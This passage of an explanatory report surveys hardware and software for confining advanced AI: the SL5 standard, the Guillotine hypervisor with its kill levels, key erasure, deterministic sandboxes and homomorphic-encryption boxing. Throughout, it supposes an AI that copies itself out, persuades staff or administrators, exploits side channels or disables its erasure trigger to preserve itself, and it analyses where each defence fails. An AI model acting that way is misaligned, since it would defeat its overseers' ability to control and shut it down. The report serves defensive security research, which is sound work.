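The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published its first draft standard a year later. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They start with buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company cannot arrange these quickly once it needs them. Dalrymple is among the contributors they thank.

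The draft describes a network with no outside connections. The most sensitive models are held in "weight enclaves" within this network, which run only software the company has tested and signed. Each enclave is confined to one building. The rooms have no windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Staff in the most thoroughly vetted of five groups may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs an escort from that group.

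Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. They also ask whether a company's own certification of its secure rooms is worth as much as a government's.

Governments have begun to work on standards. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, held a workshop whose agenda included the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). The agency also published a draft study of threats to AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). An Illinois law will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering from January 2027, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

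The leading companies still seem to be far from level 5. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The rating is consistent with Anthropic's admission in August that it could not keep out the most capable states.

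Companies are also recruiting people with experience of espionage, and OpenAI has reportedly hired some from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Even so, the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches level 5.

### Which measures would also stop an escape

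RAND's security levels address theft. Thiergart and colleagues also consider a model that tries to copy itself out of the system, which they class as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to help substantially against this, but their draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

Rules that limit what one person can do work against both threats. Whether a spy has bribed an employee or the AI has won them over, the employee still has to reach the machine, copy the weights and get the copy out of the building. Working in pairs, banning personal devices and requiring several people to approve copies make this harder. The isolated network also helps, because neither the employee nor the AI can simply send the file out.

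Vetting employees is less useful against an AI's escape. Checks before hiring may reveal ties to a foreign government, but an AI would win people over after they had started work, perhaps by appealing to sincere beliefs. Continued monitoring might catch some of these employees. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

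Encryption inside the chips has a similar limit. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to decrypt the weights internally, so that someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot read them. This would prevent an insider from getting the weights by copying the computer's memory, but it would not restrict what the AI does, since the AI has to run on the decrypted weights.

The draft also gives the AI more freedom than Dalrymple would. It is mainly meant to protect a company whose models carry out research, and it lets those models write experiments that run outside the weight enclave before people have fully reviewed them, though only in restricted environments on the isolated network. Dalrymple's checker would have to approve a plan before it left the box. A company could therefore meet the draft standard and still let an untrusted model send its researchers a great deal of unchecked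 material.

Those researchers can also remember what they read, and guards searching for drives cannot stop them from leaving with that knowledge. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some valuable technical ideas can leak in a brief conversation.

### Distance and shielding

Researchers have shown that a computer with no network connection can still leak data through side channels such as heat, sound, radio waves and power use. Keeping listeners away and blocking the signals both help, because weaker signals are harder to separate from background noise.

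In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a listener ten times as far away receives a hundredth as much. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels:

reduction = 10 log₁₀ (power before / power after).

Moving ten times as far away therefore gives a reduction of 20 decibels. A metal enclosure can do much more in less space. Thiergart and colleagues apply a US National Security Agency specification for shielded enclosures to the racks of computers in a weight enclave. The specification requires a reduction of 100 decibels across a wide range of radio frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the original power. To get the same reduction from distance alone, a listener one metre away would have to move 100 kilometres away.

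A formula from the mathematician Claude Shannon gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂ (1 + S/N).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. Suppose a leak covers a million hertz and is exactly as strong as the noise when it reaches a listener. Its capacity is a million bits per second. With 100 decibels of shielding and the same noise, the capacity falls to about 12 bits a day. Leaking a terabyte would then take almost two billion years, but the capacity would still be higher than the 2 bits a day that Dalrymple suggested.

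An enclosure also needs openings for power, cooling and data, and radio shielding does not block every kind of signal. The draft therefore adds soundproof walls, a ban on wireless devices and equipment that smooths the power supply. It bases these rooms on US intelligence agencies' standards for places that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every shielded rack needs the full 100 decibels.

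Ordinary data centres seldom have this kind of protection. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions except at classified sites. RAND asks for only basic protection at level 4 and reserves advanced measures for level 5.

### Guillotine's separate processors

In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) treat the model as the attacker. They worry that it might study its container to find a way out, or persuade a technician to alter the hardware. They propose combining special processors, supervising software and physical switches with laws that would require developers to use them.

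Guillotine is a kind of hypervisor, a program that runs and controls other software on a computer. An ordinary hypervisor shares processors with the software it supervises, and traces left there can reveal information about either one. Guillotine and the model run on separate processor cores with separate memory. No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot directly read or change it.

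Other wires let the hypervisor pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, run the program one step at a time, or turn off the power. Mickens and colleagues want to stop the model from making itself more capable, so the hardware also prevents it from adding to its own program while it runs.

The model cannot operate any device directly, including a disk, a network connection or the graphics chips that do most of an AI model's calculations. To use one, it has to write a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and writes the result in the same area. A limit on the rate of requests keeps the model from overwhelming the hypervisor.

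When the hypervisor connects to another computer, it identifies itself as the container of a potentially dangerous AI so that the other computer can apply extra safeguards. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems, which is meant to stop confined models from working together to improve themselves.

This supervision is useful only if something can recognise bad behaviour. Mickens and colleagues assume a suitable detector exists and suggest several approaches without choosing one. In its normal mode, Guillotine lets the model send any output that passes the hypervisor's checks. It has no equivalent of Dalrymple's proof certificate or his cap on plan size, and it would need both to serve as his box.

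Guillotine also conflicts with part of the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want to stop the main computer from reading what is inside the AI chips, in case a thief takes control of that computer. Guillotine's hypervisor is supposed to inspect the model's calculations at every step. A site that wanted both protections would have to let the hypervisor see inside the chips and guard the hypervisor as carefully as the weights.

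### Seven administrators and a kill switch

Guillotine has six levels of isolation, which range from normal use to the destruction of the site.

| Isolation level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It runs normally, under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed records |
| Severed | It loses access to every device, but its memory stays on for inspection |
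| Offline | All the cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system also damages the cables, so someone has to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the computers and the equipment around them |

Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. The hypervisor can tighten it without them but can never relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the model goes offline if the signals stop, so a broken connection doesn't leave it running unsupervised.

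To get the isolation relaxed, the AI would have to win over five people. It would also need five to prevent the administrators from tightening it, because any three who remained could still act. If the AI has a chance p of winning over each administrator, independently of the others, its chance of winning over at least five is

P = 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷.

The three terms give the chances of winning over exactly five, six and seven people. P is about 1 in 5,700 if p is 10%, and 23% if p is 50%. The calculation also assumes that the administrators decide independently. If one argument would convince all of them, seven administrators are no safer than one.

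The lower threshold for tightening is also risky, because three administrators can order the destruction of the data centre, through malice or by mistake. Mickens and colleagues do not set a higher threshold for the levels that cause permanent damage. At the same 10% chance for each person, the AI would win over at least three administrators about 2.6% of the time.

Destroying the building, like erasing the storage, cannot remove copies elsewhere. The owner would also lose everything inside, whereas erasing the storage could leave the machines usable.

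Guillotine is still only a design. Mickens and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, without a prototype or any measurements of its speed, cost or resistance to attack. Some of its ideas have precedents. Engineers have proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core, and Apple's devices use hardware to prevent changes to the core of their operating system. But the full design needs new processors and specially equipped buildings, and nobody knows how much a large model would slow down if the hypervisor supervised every exchange with its graphics chips.

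The design also takes effect only once the model is trained and ready for use, so it would not provide the verified environment that Dalrymple wants in place before training.

Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run. They want governments to require it for models that pose a risk to society as a whole, and to reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. Inspectors would visit each site to check the kill switches and look for signs of tampering. They would also look for new hardware, in case the model had talked someone into installing it.

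### Running a sealed site

A data centre needs more attention than a vault because chips fail, cooling systems need repairs, and developers want to install new software. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) includes the movement of materials and the presence of people among the trade-offs in protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state.

Spare parts could have been altered before they arrive, so the SL5 draft calls for inspecting critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Broken drives could also still contain data when they leave the site. RAND would rather leave a level 5 system out of service than break a security rule to repair it, which a company with paying customers would find hard to accept.

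A sealed site also needs trusted staff. Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, before allowing for holidays and illness. Somebody has to run the building, so the operators cannot keep reducing the number of people the AI might win over.

These costs multiply when a company runs its model in many places, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company can rent the server next door. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet even level 4, which requires the weights to be kept on physically separate machines.

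Training across several sites would be difficult as well. The SL5 draft does not allow direct network connections between weight enclaves, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make multi-site training infeasible.

Dalrymple's system would be easier to keep in one place than a commercial chatbot, because it would produce occasional plans instead of answering millions of customers. If one building had enough computing power to train and run it, the operators could keep every copy there. A company that also sold access to the system would probably have to secure many more buildings to the same standard.

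## Hardware that erases its own secrets

If attackers get past the guards, Dalrymple relies on zeroization, in which the hardware erases its own secrets, to leave them with nothing they can use. He discusses it in one sentence, but for decades manufacturers have sold small devices that do this, and the US government first published a security standard for them in 1994.

### Sealed units for cryptographic keys

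A cryptographic key is a secret number that a computer uses to encrypt, decrypt or sign data. Anyone who steals a bank's key may be able to read its messages or forge its signature. Many organisations therefore keep their most important keys in a hardware security module, a sealed unit that encrypts and signs data itself. Other computers send it a document and get back a signature, while the key stays inside.

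A thief might carry off the whole unit and open it elsewhere, so the better units have sensors that detect an attempt to open them and circuits that immediately erase the keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes packaging that carries an electric current. Damage to the packaging disturbs the current, which triggers the erasure.

The current US standard is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels and takes most of its detail from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Independent laboratories test each product. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the previous version to move to its historical list on 21 September 2026. The chipmaker AMD summarises the physical requirements in its guide *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

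| Level | Physical protection | Response to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components | None |
| 2 | Opaque casing, with seals or coatings that show damage | None, but the owner can see the damage later |
| 3 | Strong casing that resists probing through its openings | Immediate erasure if someone tampers with a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors covering the whole casing | Immediate erasure if someone tampers with any part of it |

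The erasure at levels 3 and 4 applies to secrets that the unit holds unencrypted. According to *Tidying Up*, a blog post about the rules, the unit must overwrite them with zeros, ones or random data. It must also erase related values, such as the checksums it uses to detect errors, and report whether the erasure finished. After a raid on an AI data centre, the keepers would need that report to judge whether the raiders might have a working copy of the AI.

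NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which the agency later retired, described level 4 units as useful in places with no physical protection. A data centre has no physical protection once raiders have overpowered its guards.

NIST warns that meeting the standard is not enough to make a unit secure. It says the main goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That may be achievable for a bank's keys, but a government might pay almost anything for the weights of a superintelligence.

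### Erasing the key instead of the data

A hardware security module has very little to erase. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times as large. Overwriting a terabyte would take 83 minutes on a hard drive that writes 200 megabytes per second, and still more than three minutes on a solid-state drive that writes 5 gigabytes per second.

The solution is to encrypt the data before storing it, and in an emergency to erase only the key. NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Self-encrypting drives, already on sale, encrypt everything in their main storage area, and their owners cannot turn the encryption off. The time needed for cryptographic erase does not depend on the amount of data, and the July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) states that it is usually a fraction of a second.

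The raiders would still get drives full of encrypted data. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would take about 10⁴⁵ years on average to find the right one. This assumes the encryption method has no flaw. The raiders could keep the drives and wait for someone to find a flaw, so the method has to remain secure for as long as the weights would be dangerous.

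Erasing the key also protects against some earlier thefts. If a spy copied the encrypted file last month but never got the key, erasing every copy of the key makes the spy's file useless too, while overwriting the original file would not affect it.

### When erasure can be trusted

NIST published the final version of these guidelines, SP 800-88 revision 2, in September 2025. They are mainly for organisations disposing of or reusing equipment, and they define three grades of sanitization, which means making data infeasible to recover.

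The lowest grade, "clear", usually means overwriting the data with the drive's ordinary commands. This protects against simple recovery attempts but can miss parts of a drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the owner can use only 900. The drive manages the rest itself, and old data may remain there.

"Purge" makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the drive reusable. Erasing the key can achieve this grade. "Destroy" gives the same protection and also makes the drive unusable, for example by melting it or burning it to ash.

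Drives are hard to destroy properly in a hurry. According to the draft, emergency measures such as shooting a hole through a drive may leave some data readable in a laboratory. Guillotine's last resort, a fire or flood, might similarly wreck the computers but leave data on some drives. Erasing a key is a better response to a raid because it finishes before anyone can interrupt it.

It works only under certain conditions. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final guidelines require encryption of at least 128-bit strength for all sensitive data on the drive. The draft rules out the method for drives that held unencrypted data before someone turned encryption on, unless the owner sanitized them first.

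The method also requires destroying every copy of the key, along with any "wrapping key" that could decrypt a stored copy. The guidelines caution against relying on the method if anyone has backed up the key or left it with a third party, though the draft makes an exception for organisations that are highly confident about how and where those copies were kept. For erasing the key itself, NIST now refers to ISO/IEC 19790, the standard that underlies FIPS 140-3.

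An AI developer would have to apply these conditions to the weights saved during training as well as to the finished model. Developers save the weights regularly so they can resume after a fault. A single unencrypted save from late in training, left on a forgotten drive, could give raiders most of what they wanted from the finished model.

### The copy in working memory

Encrypted drives do not protect a model while it is running. The computer loads the weights into working memory, where they stay unencrypted unless the hardware prevents it. Raiders could then find a complete copy in memory even after the drives' key had been erased.

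The draft advises most organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power. That makes sense for a computer being recycled, but a confined AI may be running when the raid begins. Switching off the power clears working memory, though not always instantly, so something has to keep the raiders away from the memory until it is clear.

If AI chips decrypted the weights internally, as the SL5 draft proposes, the copy in memory could stay encrypted too. The keepers could then make both copies unreadable by destroying the keys. The chips would have to protect their keys against someone who has physical possession of the chips.

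### Proposals for AI chips that respond to tampering

Interest in such chips comes partly from people who want to prove that AI systems are safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building advanced AI so that it provably meets requirements set by people. They expect AI to make the necessary proofs feasible soon, and argue that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AI. But a proof about a program applies to a real computer only if the computer runs that program correctly. Someone who opens and alters the computer can stop it from doing so, which is why both this approach and Dalrymple's need hardware that resists tampering.

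*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design for such hardware, called flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold one or more AI chips, all their memory, and a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chips and the outside world. This processor could enforce rules about what the chips may do. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secrets inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign statements about its work. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

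*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes attackers who want to keep their tampering secret from those who don't mind being noticed. Seals that show damage discourage the first group but do little against the second. To protect against the second group, the design needs an enclosure that disables the chip. Raiders who storm a data centre belong to the second group.

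In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple describes in more detail how the chip could protect its memory. The chip would derive its decryption keys from "physically unclonable functions", circuits whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental differences in manufacturing. Fuses buried among these circuits would disable the chip if it detected tampering, so that it could neither compute nor reveal its data.

The enclosure would have sensors for heat, mechanical force and electrical interference. It would also emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask any signals leaking from inside. Dalrymple wants the design to work with a connection that lets data in but not out. The keepers could then send the chip new rules, perhaps every ten minutes, without giving a confined AI another way to send messages.

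Hardware security modules and self-encrypting drives are commercial products, whereas flexHEG is a design. Dalrymple says that verified software is clearly possible, but that it is less certain whether hardware can be protected from physical attack. He divides the design into six smaller problems, not all of which, he says, are completely solved.

One difficulty is getting heat out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. A leading AI chip can give off about a kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater. The chips also exchange huge amounts of data with their neighbours, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that both cooling and fast connections have to cross the wall of the enclosure.

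*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that nobody has extensively tested existing protections against tampering on the powerful chips used to train AI. Attackers would have more reason to study these protections once important AI systems depended on them. The long record of hardware security modules is therefore only limited evidence that the same approach would work for an AI data centre.

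### Erasing in time

For Dalrymple's measure to work during a raid, the keepers need

time to detect + time to decide + time to erase < time to reach the weights.

Erasing the key makes the third term tiny, so the other two matter most. If a guard takes five minutes to confirm an alarm and the raiders reach the machines in four, the raiders get the weights, however fast the erasure is. An automatic trigger removes the guard's delay, but then nobody can stop it from acting on a false alarm.

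The trigger can also fail, or someone can switch it off. One defence is to keep the key in memory that needs constant power, so that a power failure erases the key too. AMD sells a monitoring system that can erase keys from battery-backed memory of this kind. However, a flat battery can destroy the key even when there is no attack.

Maintenance staff will sometimes need to switch off the sensors. The keepers could require several people to approve this, as RAND recommends for copying weights, and move the key elsewhere before the sensors go off. The AI itself must have no control over the trigger, because a system that wants to preserve itself would have a reason to disable it.

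Even a perfect trigger protects only the site where it is installed. If a company runs its model in 20 data centres and erases it in one, 19 copies remain, along with any unencrypted copy that has already been moved elsewhere. If the AI persuades an employee to copy the weights during a normal shift, there may be no break-in for the sensors to detect.

### False alarms and backups

Sensors that trigger the erasure of secrets will sometimes do so when there is no attack. FIPS 140-3 requires level 4 units to protect themselves when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range, because an attacker may have caused the change. NIST's retired draft describes features that detect such changes and erase the secrets. In a data centre, a broken cooling pump could set off the same sensors.

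Large sites would have more false alarms. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures, each giving a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, would have about ten a year. If each false alarm erased the whole model, the keepers would lose it every five weeks or so. If each enclosure erased only its own keys, they would have to reload or replace about ten enclosures' worth of chips a year, which a large company could easily afford. The keepers could erase everything only when several enclosures, or an enclosure and the building's own alarms, went off together. Raiders who opened just one enclosure would then get at most the part of the model inside it, provided no enclosure held the keys to the others.

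Whether the keepers should erase everything depends on the probability p that the alarm is real, the harm L that a theft would cause, and the cost C of erasing the model unnecessarily. Erasure is worthwhile if

pL > (1 − p)C.

If one alarm in 100 is real, erasing the model at every alarm is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than 99 times as much harm as a needless erasure. For a model that would cost $1 billion to train again, the theft would have to do more than $99 billion of harm. Keepers who think an escape could be catastrophic should accept this, but a company that sees the model mainly as a product might be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive or turn them off.

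A backup makes false alarms much cheaper. If restoring the model costs $1 million, erasure is worthwhile whenever a theft would do more than $99 million of harm. But the backup is another copy that someone could steal. If the keepers encrypt it, they can store it almost anywhere, as long as they protect the key.

They can also divide the key between two places, an arrangement that the 2009 draft calls "split knowledge". If the key is k, they choose a random number r of the same length and calculate

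s = k ⊕ r,

where ⊕ gives 0 for each pair of matching bits and 1 for each pair that differ. If k is 1011 and r is 0110, then s is 1101. Someone who finds only r or only s learns nothing about the key, but anyone with both can recover it, because s ⊕ r = k.

The people who hold the two parts can therefore undo the erasure. Raiders might threaten them, and the AI might try to persuade them that the emergency is over. They need at least as much protection as the people who can enter the data centre, and the AI should have no way to contact them. Without these safeguards, it would be safer to have no backup and retrain the model after a false alarm.

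## Verified, deterministic and encrypted computation

Dalrymple's three measures depend on the computer inside the box working as its designers intended. If the software has a flaw, data might bypass the cap on plans, or the AI might disable the trigger that erases its weights. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving that the software keeps the AI isolated and making the results of each computation depend only on its stated inputs. They could also run the AI in encrypted form, so that even the computer running it cannot read the AI's computations.

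### From a helicopter to a data centre

Dalrymple's evidence for verified isolation is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012. Its engineers rewrote critical software for a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and proved that important parts of it met their specifications. Professional hackers then attacked the vehicles. In one test, they started with full control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls from it.

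A box must isolate the AI in the same way that the helicopter's software isolated the camera. But the helicopter's programs were much simpler than the software that runs an AI. seL4, the verified core that kept those programs apart, has about 10,000 lines of code, and its original proof took around 20 person-years. An AI data centre depends on millions of lines of drivers, compilers and networking software, much of it written for graphics chips that HACMS never covered. Dalrymple acknowledged that AI computers would need much more engineering, but was confident it would succeed.

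In 2025 he told ARIA that his leading candidate for the next test was a verified firewall, a much smaller project than a data centre. It would protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He hoped AI would make this kind of verification faster and cheaper. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. The seL4 proofs, for example, do not cover timing leaks, so a program might obey every proven limit on what it can read and still learn something from how long a task takes.

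### What a deterministic program can learn

In *Side-channels* (2022), Dalrymple argued that engineers can stop a program from learning about its surroundings in this way, even though they cannot stop information about the program from leaking out.

A deterministic program always gives the same result for the same inputs, just as a correct long division has the same answer in a noisy classroom and a quiet library. You cannot tell from the answer which room the pupil was in. If X stands for the stated inputs, including the program itself, E for everything else about the surroundings, and Y for the result, then

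Y = f(X), and so I(Y; E | X) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the measure Metere used for hidden messages. The equation means that once you know the inputs, you can learn nothing more about the surroundings from the result. The same is true of every intermediate step, so an AI that runs as a deterministic program can learn about its surroundings only from its inputs, however intelligent it is. Dalrymple thought it might also learn that its operators had at least a certain amount of computing power, but he was unsure even of that, because they might have found a shortcut.

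Outgoing information is different because a physical computer has to do the calculation, and an observer can measure its side channels. Even with distance and shielding, anyone who receives the answer also learns when it arrived.

Dalrymple set two conditions for keeping a particular subject, such as human psychology or virology, from an AI:

- **The training data must not reveal it.** The data should be just as likely in a universe where different physical laws apply and octopus-like minds built the AI. Games of Go that a system plays against itself meet this test. A simulation of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws would be more useful for engineering, but slightly riskier.
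- **The sandbox must be deterministic.** The program gets no clock, network access, source of random numbers or other unpredictable input, and the memory corrects its own errors.

He warned that laboratories would not meet either condition by default, and urged people working on AGI to push for at least one. Ordinary sandboxing products are not fully deterministic, but software that runs blockchain contracts has to be, because thousands of computers must produce the same result each time.

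### Rounding, clocks and cosmic rays

Commenters on *Side-channels* doubted that real computers could match this ideal. One pointed out that even a correct calculation can give hints about the machine, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The result therefore reveals the order of the additions, which may reveal how many processors shared the work.

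Dalrymple replied that binary numbers and the usual ways of rounding them are natural choices that many alien engineers would also make. He would filter out the features that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answered that each remaining design choice still gives away a few bits of information, and nobody knows how many an AI would need. Twenty yes-or-no choices would be enough to pick out one design from about a million. But these are fixed facts about the hardware, and an AI could not use them to learn about the people in the building or their recent activities.

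Another commenter mentioned known processor flaws that let a program read data it should not have access to. Dalrymple answered that such attacks rely on clocks or other unpredictable features, which his sandbox would remove. The commenter objected that a program might find something else on a faulty chip to use as a clock, and thought it would be easier to build a processor without such flaws. Dalrymple's conclusion follows if the computer is deterministic, so the dispute is about whether engineers can make it deterministic.

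Memory errors are a small exception that everyone accepted. Cosmic rays and ageing parts occasionally change a stored bit, and the program could notice. Dalrymple cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had taken 1 to 3 million device-hours. With the highest figures, the expected number of faults is

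3,000,000 × 20 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.06,

so about one such training run in 17 would have a fault. Larger runs would have more. At the same rate, a run of 300 million device-hours would expect six.

Dalrymple's second answer is more convincing for large runs. The few bits that get in this way are almost completely random, and no program can extract facts about life on Earth from them. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) puts the chance of learning anything useful from them at zero. That is too strong, because heat can also cause errors and their frequency may therefore depend slightly on the surroundings. Dalrymple was prepared to "bet the farm" that an AI built for one task could not learn virology through side channels if its developers took reasonable care. He still wanted strong error correction, partly because a single changed bit could reverse the sign of a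 system's goal.

### Making graphics chips repeat themselves

Training or running a large AI model means dividing the work among many graphics chips, which may finish their parts in a different order each time. A commenter thought this would rule out determinism. Dalrymple replied that engineers can fix the order in which the chips combine their results, although some chips then have to wait for others. He said the leading methods for very large training runs already did this for other reasons, and he expected no noticeable loss of speed.

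Commercial language models did not behave this way. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, on settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different ones. The main cause was that servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which numbers are added and therefore how the results are rounded. Each customer's answer depended partly on how busy the service was, which is the kind of outside information Dalrymple wanted to exclude.

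The company rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on other requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an early version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A confined system has no other customers, so its operators could avoid much of this slowdown by giving it work in groups of a fixed size.

Determinism also makes the system easier to check, because the operators can run the same job on two separate machines and compare the results. If the results differ, something other than the stated inputs has affected at least one of the machines.

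### Knowledge that is already inside

Dalrymple's condition on training data excludes almost every leading AI model. He named three large collections of web pages, other text and videos, none of which had been assembled with this kind of care. Determinism cannot stop a language model from learning about people and computers from such text, because the text is one of the stated inputs.

Running a model deterministically can keep out much of the information about recent events. The model has no access to today's date, who is on duty or whether its operators acted on its last answer, unless someone includes these details in its input. This makes it harder for the model to tailor a message to a particular guard, but not to write one that would persuade many kinds of people.

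Dalrymple's later proposal has a similar problem even if its developers avoid human text. To plan for an electricity grid, the system needs a model of the grid and of what could go wrong. The operators can leave out employees' names and the layout of the data centre, but they cannot hide that the grid exists and that people depend on it.

Information theory gives a general limit here too. A deterministic system's results can reveal no more about the outside world than its inputs do:

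I(Y; E) ≤ I(X; E).

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related result about control systems, such as thermostats. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about the thing it controls lets it remove at most one extra bit of disorder beyond what it could remove without measuring.

In 2023 this result inspired a proposal called "input boxing". If an escape would require at least N bits of information about the outside world, a system whose starting knowledge and later inputs total fewer than N bits cannot reliably escape, however well it reasons. Similarly, if Anna lives in one of 1,024 houses, you need 10 bits to be sure which one. With only 7 bits, you would still have eight houses to choose from, though you might guess correctly.

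Critics of such limits point out that one small piece of information can lead to much more, as when a short password gives access to a whole library. The password is useless to a system that cannot reach the library, so the operators have to limit everything the system could look up afterwards. They could also delay its inputs by a day, which would make it harder for the system to react to events.

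N is hard to set because nobody knows how few bits a superintelligence would need to escape. The limit could be useful for a system trained only on games or simulated physics, but a language model trained on trillions of words from the internet has probably exceeded it before anyone confines it.

### Computing without being able to read

A computer running an AI emits heat and radio noise even when information is withheld from the AI. Cryptographic boxing is meant to make those signals meaningless by running the AI under homomorphic encryption.

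For example, suppose Anna wants a friend to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. She adds a secret 500 to the first and a secret 700 to the second, and gives the friend 512 and 730. The friend returns the sum, 1,242. Anna subtracts the 1,200 she added and gets 42.

This method handles only addition. Fully homomorphic encryption also handles multiplication, and addition and multiplication together are enough to build any computation. Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic method in 2009. Gentry (2010) wrote in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a worker without the key can do complicated processing on data without ever seeing them.

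The next year Paul Christiano, who later became known for work on training AI from human feedback, proposed using this to confine a hostile AI. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined asking the AI to design a second AI that is provably friendly. The scheme works like this:

1. The keepers create a public key for encrypting data and a secret key for decrypting them. They keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run the AI.
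2. They encrypt the AI's program and all the information it needs, and load the encrypted versions onto the computer.
3. The computer runs the AI without decrypting anything, and the AI's answer comes out encrypted too.
4. The keepers destroy the AI.
5. A checking program tests the encrypted answer against the specification. The keepers decrypt only its verdict, which is a single bit.
6. If the answer failed, they decrypt nothing more. If it passed, they run the second AI, still in encrypted form, and decrypt only what it produces.

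The security argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the hostile AI could detectably affect the world while it was running. Someone watching for the effect could then tell an encrypted copy of the AI from an encrypted harmless program. But good encryption makes it infeasible to tell encrypted programs apart, so the AI can have no such effect. The computer still gives off heat and noise, but these reveal nothing about what the AI is thinking.

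The computer cannot detect whether the AI has finished, so it must run for as long as the longest permitted calculation would take. This means the AI cannot use the running time to send a message.

Christiano recognised that the secret key was a weak point. Using the key produces heat and radio noise, and a powerful enough AI with detailed sensor data might recover the key from these. He suggested handling the key on a quantum computer, or destroying it and inventing a new way to reveal the final answer.

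Most of the debate was about how to check the AI's answer. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak part, but said the quarantine would work with any test. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), compares the AI to a genie in a bottle who can speak only through a filter and can always refuse to help.

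Another commenter suggested having the AI write a textbook that would teach people to build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano was very afraid of giving the AI such a powerful way to influence readers, even if several generations of researchers rewrote the book before anyone used it. Encryption would have kept the AI isolated while it wrote the textbook, but would not have protected the people who studied it.

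### How slow encrypted AI is today

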